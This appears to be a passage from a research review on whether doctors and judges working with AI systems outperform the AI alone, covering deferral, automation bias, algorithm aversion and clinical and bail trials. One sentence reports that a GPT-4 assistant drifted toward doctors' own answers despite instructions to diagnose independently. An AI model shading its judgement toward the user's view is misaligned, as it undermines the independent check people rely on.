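Letting the software clear scans alone would save far more time. In earlier studies of the same version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were on scans that scored 10. If the trial was similar, single readers found about 34 to 44 of its 338 screen-detected cancers on scans that scored 1 to 9, and the software would have missed those cancers if it had cleared all those scans alone. A hospital could miss fewer cancers by letting the software clear only the scans with the lowest scores.

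Some evidence also supports going further. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews, AI reading alone found 98% as many cancers as standard reading, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%. However, mammograms suit this kind of division unusually well. Unlike in an emergency room, every case arrives in the same format, most of the people examined are healthy, and doctors eventually learn about most of what they missed.

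### Knowing who is right on which case

A hospital that divides cases between doctors and an AI system needs to know how well each judges each kind of case. Researchers can estimate this from old cases that both have judged. Once the system takes over some cases, though, doctors stop judging them, so the hospital can no longer see whether the doctors would have done better. Researchers studying bail had a similar problem because they could not see what jailed defendants would have done if released. The hospital could give a random sample of cases to both, but this would use up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

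Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trial and error, but they accept that this method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A hospital, for example, can't let a system treat a few hundred patients with suspected tears to find out how many die.

Letting the doctor choose which cases to hand over doesn't solve the problem either. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) points out that people make this choice by category, grouping cases that look the same to them. If two patients' chest pains seem identical to the doctor, she will hand over both or neither, even if the system is excellent with one and poor with the other.

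Uncertainty about an AI's reliability also limits what a person can safely gain from it. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in a simple statistical model that someone who knows exactly how reliable an AI is can benefit from any useful information it adds. If she doesn't know, she can still be sure of a benefit when the AI's errors tend to run in the opposite direction to her own. When they tend to run in the same direction, she can be sure of a benefit only if the AI is good enough and her own judgement is poor enough. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found that the errors did tend to run in the same direction.

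Even a rule that almost always identified the system's errors correctly could have side effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could hide every wrong AI prediction, along with a few correct ones. For each hidden prediction, clinicians instead saw a message that the model deferred to them.

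On these difficult judgements, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time before they had any AI, and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Clinicians who saw the message also left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians did without AI. Perhaps some took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although all had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide deferred cases as they would without AI, and this experiment suggests that such simulations can overestimate the benefits of deferral.

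### What is left for people

If a system takes the easy cases, people are left with the hard ones and may have too little time for them. Suppose a doctor sees 30 patients in a 300-minute shift, 20 easy ones who take 5 minutes each and 10 hard ones who take 20. If the system takes the easy patients and the hospital still expects her to see 30, all of them will be hard cases, and she will have 10 minutes for each, half of what she needs. But the rule for dividing the cases was based on how well she did when she had 20 minutes.

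Tiredness has a similar effect. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticizes most earlier methods for treating people's accuracy as constant, and proposes a rule that tracks how much work a person has already done. If a doctor is right about a certain kind of case 85% of the time in the morning and 70% by the end of her shift, and a system is right 75% of the time all day, she should get those cases in the morning and the system should get them at the end of her shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a method that estimates such changes from a person's recent results. It could work well for image reading, where there are many cases and someone can check the answers quickly. An emergency doctor may not learn for weeks whether she was right, which is too late to adjust for her tiredness during that shift.

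Doctors also learn from easy cases. A trainee who has seen a thousand ordinary heart attacks can more easily notice when one patient's pain is odd. Experienced doctors may lose skills too, as Sánchez reports from a study of colonoscopy. The Swedish trial can't show how serious this would be, because its radiologists kept reading ordinary scans.

A hospital could reserve some easy cases for its doctors so that they stay skilled enough to treat other patients, but the patients in the reserved cases would face more mistakes. If the system is right about 97% of these cases and the doctors are right about 90%, the doctors will make about seven more mistakes than the system would in every 100 cases.

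## Whether a person with AI advice does better than the AI alone

A hospital could have a doctor decide every case with advice from an AI system, instead of dividing the cases between them. The easy test of this arrangement is whether she decides better with the advice than without it. Complementarity also requires her to decide better than the AI would alone, which is harder.

If patients insist on a doctor or the law requires one, the hospital only needs to know whether AI advice helps her. If the hospital could let the AI decide, it also needs to know whether a doctor with AI advice does better than the AI alone, because a doctor who worsens more of the AI's answers than she improves is harming patients. Emanuel and his co-authors predict that doctors will do this once AI is consistently better than they are. Evidence that AI advice helps doctors doesn't refute this prediction, because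 it compares doctors who have the advice with doctors who don't, rather than with the AI alone.

### When overruling the AI helps

Suppose a doctor and an AI system judge the same 1,000 patients separately. The AI is correct on 900 of them and the doctor on 740.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right | 700 | 40 |
| Doctor wrong | 200 | 60 |

Now the doctor sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. Choosing between their two answers can't fix the 60 cases that both got wrong. Her choice affects the result only in the 240 cases where exactly one of them is right. Suppose she overrules the AI in half of the 40 cases where only she is right, and in a tenth of the 200 where only the AI is right. She corrects 20 of the AI's errors and adds 20 of her own. Together they are right about 900 patients, the same number as the AI alone.

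The advice has helped the doctor a lot, since she would have been right about only 740 patients without it. But the AI alone would have made as many correct decisions. She has some skill at spotting its mistakes, and is five times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong and she is right as when it is right and she is wrong. But the second situation is five times as common, so she introduces as many errors as she corrects.

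In general, let *b* be the number of cases in which only the person is right and *c* the number in which only the AI is right. If she overrules the AI in a share *p* of the first group and a share *q* of the second, then

change in correct decisions = *pb* − *qc*.

She improves on the AI only if *p*/*q* is greater than *c*/*b*. She can add at most *b*, by overruling the AI in all 40 cases where only she is right and in none of the 200 where only the AI is right.

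This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the 20 errors she caught were missed torn aortas and the 20 she added were needless scans, she would have helped her patients greatly.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version for yes-or-no decisions. If the person always keeps an answer that she and the AI agree on, the pair does better than either alone if and only if two conditions hold: she corrects more of the AI's errors than she introduces, and the AI's advice corrects more of her errors than it causes. When the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first condition needs checking.

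They then counted the errors in seven sets of clinical results. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision.

| What the doctors judged | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | AI errors caught | Errors introduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
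| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Doctors with AI advice did better than doctors without it in every row of the table. They did better than the AI alone only in the last three rows, where doctors without advice also did better than the AI.

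Campagner and colleagues call the other four results a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that the doctors did worse than the AI mainly because they ignored good advice. The radiologists reading knee scans gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times, but they kept a wrong answer despite the AI's right one 238 times. The other three results show the same pattern.

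The radiologists also weren't very selective about when to follow the AI. They kept their own answer in 91% of the cases where only they were right and in 84% of those where only the AI was right. The doctors looking for growths in the bowel kept theirs in 64% and 23% of such cases, so they changed their minds more often, and mostly when they should have. They and the doctors reading spinal X-rays used a real AI system, while the doctors in the other five studies used a simulated one. Perhaps real mistakes are easier to recognize than simulated ones, but two studies are too few to tell.

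### What 106 experiments found

The meta-analysis behind Emanuel's argument, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is much broader. It covers 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. Many experiments had several versions, which gave 370 results to compare. To put different tasks on one scale, the meta-analysis expresses differences in standard deviations (*Hedges' g*).

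| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
| --- | --- |
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creative tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, AI advice improved people's performance, but people with AI advice still did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This loss occurred only in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, people working with AI did better than either alone. That gain could be chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that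 a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person then picked one. Diagnosis and bail are decisions of this kind.

Whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone mattered even more. In one set of experiments, similar volunteers used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%.

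Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be true, but people's starting points explain part of the pattern. Someone who starts out better than the AI needs only a slight improvement to beat both the AI's score and their own unaided score. The people judging hotel reviews improved by 14 points but still did worse than the AI alone, because they had started 18 points behind it.

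Results also varied very widely around the average, and Vaccaro and colleagues could not explain most of this variation. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but it could easily be due to chance.

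The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so none could have used a model newer than GPT-4. Many participants were online workers or students, but results from medicine are similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and others of 52 health care studies. In those studies, AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than the researchers had expected.

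### Trials with doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of a language model as a doctor's assistant, which was run in late 2023 and is now dated. Fifty US physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Other physicians graded the participants' reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

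The doctors may never have received advice as good as the answers GPT-4 gave alone, so the result may not mean that they failed to use good advice. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas the doctors wrote their own questions, and many had rarely or never used a chatbot. Goh and colleagues also warned against reading the result as support for letting AI diagnose alone, since clinicians had selected and summarized the facts of every case.

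A later trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), used the same six cases and made sure that the doctors saw a full analysis from the AI. The 70 physicians pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 set up to diagnose it independently. The system could then compare its answers with the doctor's, point out where they disagreed and criticize both. This design closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI but did not put the doctors ahead. Doctors scored 75% before they saw any AI output, 82% with AI help when they gave their own answers first, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly better than either group with AI help.

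Doctors who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's opinion scored about nine points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it at the start. One possible reason is that the AI's opinion wasn't independent of theirs. The doctors had pasted in their answers along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that the AI drifted towards those answers despite its instructions.

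Doctors have gained more from stronger models, but the gap between doctors with AI and the AI alone has also widened. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37% of the time. Another group, who could revise their answers after seeing a suggestion from GPT-5, reached 57%. GPT-5 alone reached 77%.

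The doctors' revisions explain the remaining gap. They started with 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right one, and they corrected 85 of them. Of their 69 answers that were right at the start, they gave up only one after a wrong suggestion. Like the radiologists reading knee scans, they were much too reluctant to change their minds. Bentegeac and colleagues think training might help, and cite a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and others in which doctors first took a course on using AI. Those doctors scored 71%, compared with 43% for doctors without AI.

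AI advice doesn't always clearly improve on a person's unaided judgement, which is an easier test than beating the AI alone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment on radiology cases, a model's ordinary answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

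Most of these doctors were reading finished case descriptions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that worked during simulated consultations. Physicians diagnosed correctly in 75% of 140 consultations with the assistant and 65% of 120 without it.

Advice also takes time to read. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes to each case. For a doctor who sees 30 patients in a shift, that would add an hour. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual definition of complementarity leaves out drawbacks such as this extra time. It also leaves out how large the gain is and how good the result is overall. A pair that is right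 45% of the time counts as complementary if each member alone is right 40% of the time.

### An assistant for real patients

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the officer fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one means there is optional advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must read it before continuing but can ignore it.

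*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the assistant. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The officers also seemed to learn from the assistant, because the share of visits that initially set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. In later phone calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant.

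Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, collaborated on the study, so both had an interest in a good result. The reviewers saw only the records, so an assistant that prompts officers to write fuller notes could make the care look better than it was.

A randomized trial followed in the same network, and it is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against Emanuel. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covered 9,691 patients and again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records with AI. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

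Ranji was right that the trial didn't show healthier patients, but the assistant may still have helped them. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect when 98% of patients recover anyway. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The AI cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small benefit could be worth having.

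Unused advice was a problem here too. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 284 cases. Some officers, though probably not most, may have had good reasons that they didn't write down.

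Neither Kenyan study let the AI treat patients alone, so they bear only on the easy test.

### Pooling separate judgements

A doctor who sees the AI's advice has to decide how much it should count. A fixed formula can make that decision for her.

Suppose a doctor's estimates of the chance of a torn aorta are typically off by 10 percentage points and an AI's by 5. Neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent. If the doctor's estimate gets a weight of *w* and the AI's gets the rest,

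average squared error = (1 − *w*)² × 5² + *w*² × 10².

| Weight on the doctor's estimate | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (AI alone) | 25 |
| 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 1 (doctor alone) | 100 |

The doctor is much less accurate than the AI, but giving her estimate a fifth of the weight improves the result because her errors partly cancel the AI's. If she treats the AI as an equal and averages the two estimates, the result is worse than the AI's own estimate. Whether the combined estimate is more accurate than the AI alone therefore depends on who combines the two opinions and how.

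*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one standard measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but giving them its results didn't improve their accuracy on average, apparently because they gave those results too little weight.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used a formula to combine diagnoses from physicians and language models. They took 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for doctors, and more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had already submitted. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their top five diagnoses for every case.

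Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis received a score from every contributor who listed it, equal to the contributor's weight divided by the diagnosis's position on their list. The weights were based on accuracy on a separate set of cases. The diagnosis with the highest total score was the pooled answer.

In an invented example, a model has a weight of 1 and two doctors have a weight of 0.8 each.

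| Contributor | First choice | Second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Heart attack: 1.0 | Torn aorta: 0.5 |
| First doctor | Clot in the lung: 0.8 | Torn aorta: 0.4 |
| Second doctor | Inflamed heart lining: 0.8 | Torn aorta: 0.4 |

The torn aorta has the highest score, 1.3, although nobody put it first. This works because a patient's condition can be misdiagnosed in many ways but has few correct diagnoses, so points for wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses and rarely add up to a high score.

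Pooling one physician's list of possible diagnoses with one model's gave better results than either list alone. Groups that combined physicians and models also did better than groups of only physicians or only models. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Models' diagnoses were more like one another's than like physicians', especially when the models were wrong, so a second model was a poorer safeguard against a model's errors than a physician was.

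Four of the five models were better than the average physician, and adding a physician still improved them. This contradicts the third step of Emanuel's argument as a general rule, because an AI can be better than doctors and still do worse alone than with their help. His prediction does fit the usual arrangement, in which the doctor sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision.

Zöller and colleagues accept that the improvement would probably be smaller in practice. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value and left out many of the ordinary ones. Also, nobody used the pooled diagnoses to treat patients.

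Pooling also gives supporters of augmentation less than they want. If the formula's answer takes effect, no person has made the decision, though a doctor has contributed to it. If a doctor receives the pooled answer as advice, she again faces the original problem of deciding when to overrule it. Zöller and colleagues leave that arrangement for future experiments. They also mention a cheaper one, in which a hospital asks a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure.

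### As the AI improves

A better AI leaves less for a person to correct. Suppose the AI in the first example improves from 900 correct answers to 980, while the doctor stays at 740 and is still right in 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong. She alone is then right in 8 cases, and the AI alone is right in 248. To improve on the AI's results, she would have to be more than 31 times as likely to overrule it when she alone is right as when it alone is right. Even perfect judgement about when to overrule it would add only 8 correct decisions.

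Pooling also helps less when the AI is more accurate. If the AI's estimates were typically off by 2 points instead of 5, the best weight for the doctor's estimate would fall from 20% to about 4%. Including her estimate at that weight would reduce the squared error by 4% instead of 20%, and any weight above 8% would make the result worse than the AI's estimate alone. Her errors would also have to be less correlated with the AI's. In this calculation, her estimate is useful only if that correlation is lower than the AI's typical error divided by hers, a limit that would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

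In the study by Zöller and colleagues, adding a physician helped the worst model most and the best model least. All five models in the study are now several generations old.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared a newer model, GPT-5-mini, with more than 420 members of the public on a wider range of questions, which involved reading long texts, checking facts, applying specialist knowledge and spotting deception. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer among people was right 49.9%. The majority answer was right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have scored about 78%.

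The best rule found for choosing between the AI's answer and the people's answer scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. The rule compared how confident the AI and the people were, but the AI's confidence was a poor indicator of when it was wrong, and on the questions about deception it was no indicator at all. Most of the possible gain could not be achieved because nobody could tell which answer to use.

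Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, an increase that could be due to chance.

Experts would presumably have been right more often when the AI was wrong, especially on the specialist questions. But the leading models of late 2026 are much better than GPT-5-mini, so people would have fewer errors to catch. Agarwal and colleagues' estimate that people added almost nothing to GPT-5.6 Sol's fact-checking is consistent with this.

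In almost all the comparisons with AI alone, the person and the AI receive the same description or picture, so the person knows nothing about the case that the AI doesn't. A doctor with extra information, such as the man's remark about his back, has a specific reason to overrule the AI, so her overrides should be more selective than those of someone who merely disagrees. These experiments therefore probably understate what a doctor adds at the bedside, at least until the AI questions patients itself.

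Microsoft's planned trial of MAI-DxO in Boston could help to measure whether doctors with AI advice do better than the AI alone. If the researchers report how often only the doctors are right and how often only the system is, a hospital could work out how selective its own doctors would need to be about overriding the system.

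## Whether people know when to overrule the system

A doctor who can overrule an AI system improves on it only if she overrules it mostly when it is wrong. People fail at this in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A doctor with this bias might give the man with chest pain the blood thinner even after he has told her about his back. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. It might lead a doctor to ignore a correct warning about the man's aorta because the system was wrong about another patient last week.

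### Accepting wrong advice

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated plane while watching gauges. Some students had an automated aid that usually told them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid missed something, these students noticed it only 59% of the time, while students watching the same gauges without an aid noticed it 97% of the time.

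Expertise gives some protection against accepting a system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
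| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but still followed or half-followed them in most cases.

Workload also affects whether people notice a system's failures. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to monitor an automated system. People who had two other tasks to do at the same time missed many failures if the system's reliability never varied. The problem disappeared when monitoring was their only task. An emergency doctor with thirty orders to approve is much closer to the people who had several tasks.

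The radiologists and students had to catch each error from a single picture or reading. Doctors who treat many patients can also discover that an AI is wrong by seeing who recovers. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors do this. Doctors recruited online treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether that patient had recovered.

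The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for all | Drug works for nobody |
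| --- | --- | --- |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' trust in the AI's labels produced misleading evidence in the labels' favour. The doctors gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A doctor who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare only the patients she had treated. A difference in recovery rates can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. There, the doctors who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it more highly, perhaps because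 they had seen more people take it and get better.

The experiments are better evidence about labels than about AI. Neither had a comparison group whose labels came from a person, and members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version that didn't say the labels came from an AI. The doctors' attitudes to AI also made no clear difference to how they used the drug. Vinas and colleagues accept that trusting a classification may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease. In practice, a doctor would usually know much more, and could be suspicious of a label that didn't fit the patient.

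### Rejecting good advice

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Their participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course, and chose whether a bonus for accuracy would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though they had usually seen it do better than a person. Seeing a model make mistakes seems to damage people's trust in it more than seeing a person make worse ones.

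People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer its advice to a person's. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The exception was national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than members of the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experience can therefore lead people to reject an AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

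Responsibility for a decision can make people more willing to use AI, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. Participants could decide for themselves or pass the decision on, some to an AI and others to another participant. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, those offered the AI passed the decision on significantly more often, although they knew almost nothing about how it would choose. People also rated an AI's moral abilities more highly when they could leave the decision to it, which suggests that they were partly looking for an excuse to do so.

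In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to judge whether statements about food were true, with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who generally prefer to leave decisions to others looked at ChatGPT's answers more often and spent less time reading its explanations. In a hospital that lets doctors decide when to consult an AI, the heaviest users may therefore be the least likely to check its answers.

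### Bail judges who override an algorithm

The best evidence on how professionals use advice in their daily work comes from bail hearings, since experiments with imaginary patients and food facts can't show this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast. An algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as age and past arrests, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

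A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she thinks it is wrong about who is risky. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They based the estimate on differences between judges, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York.

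On average, the judges' choices increased the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random.

The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise resembled their colleagues in background, politics and years of experience. They also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. They differed in how they used details in the defendant's report that the algorithm didn't have, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charges, and any warning from a court officer that the defendant might be dangerous.

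The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which barely predicts risk, and too little to the officer's warnings, which are a strong predictor. In a survey, they rated demographic facts such as race as far more important in setting bail than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

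Angelova and colleagues then built a model that predicted each judge's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The weaker judges did worse than the model of themselves, as the judges in Dawes's study of student grades had, while the better judges outperformed theirs. The better judges added useful information to those inputs, whereas most of what the weaker judges added was noise.

This is good evidence that some people can recognize a broken-leg case, but it is less helpful for designing a court system. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the six good ones reliably, so a court couldn't let only those judges override the algorithm. Much of their extra information was also in a written report, so a better algorithm could use it too. Some of their success may have come from preventing arrests rather than predicting them, since they more often released people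 on condition that they get counselling or treatment for drug use.

### Two randomized trials in court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested how an algorithm affected bail decisions by showing its advice to the judge in a random half of cases. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, is a widely used risk score based on age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. The judge could require cash bail or release the defendant on a signed promise to return to court.

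Random assignment helps with the problem of unseen outcomes because researchers can compare the two halves of a trial without knowing which individual defendants would have offended. Suppose each half has 100 defendants, and the judge requires cash bail from 25 of them. Among the 75 released without cash bail, 15 commit a crime in the half where she doesn't have the system's advice, and 12 in the half where she does. Both halves should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without cash bail, so with the advice she must have required it from about three more of them and from about three fewer people who would not have offended.

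In the real trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when she couldn't see it and 75% when she could. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often she made either kind of mistake. She also didn't seem to get better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

Following the algorithm every time would probably have been worse. In the half of cases where the judge couldn't see its recommendations, the algorithm recommended cash bail for about 37% of defendants, while she required it for 25%. The extra cases included many people who would have caused no trouble. Someone whose only aim in setting bail is to prevent violent crime could still prefer the algorithm, but only if they consider an unnecessary cash bail less than about a third as bad as releasing a person who then commits a violent crime.

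This result and the finding that most judges did worse than an algorithm can both be true, because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested an algorithm's actual recommendations, including the level of risk at which it recommended cash bail. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still set that level too high or too low. A judge who overrides it for that reason may be right, even if she is worse than the algorithm at ranking defendants.

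*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial of the same risk score in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there decided from paper files without a hearing, and the score was more lenient than they were. In the half of the trial where judges didn't see the score, 53% of all cases ended in cash bail although the score would have recommended release. Showing judges the score reduced this to 46%. Imai and colleagues show that the more harm someone thinks cash bail does compared with a new crime, the more the decisions made with the score look like an improvement.

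The Dane County result may also be weak evidence about other judges because only one judge took part, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. She saw the score in every second case, and may have paid less attention to it than if she had seen it every time. Raji and Liu describe this possible effect mathematically but didn't measure it.

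*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) finds that, across the research on courts, risk scores have had modest effects at most, and it finds no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, a risk score's influence on sentencing declined over time. However, judges do respond to advice that makes a decision easier to defend. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that, in borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if an algorithm recommended it.

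### Losing the skill to disagree

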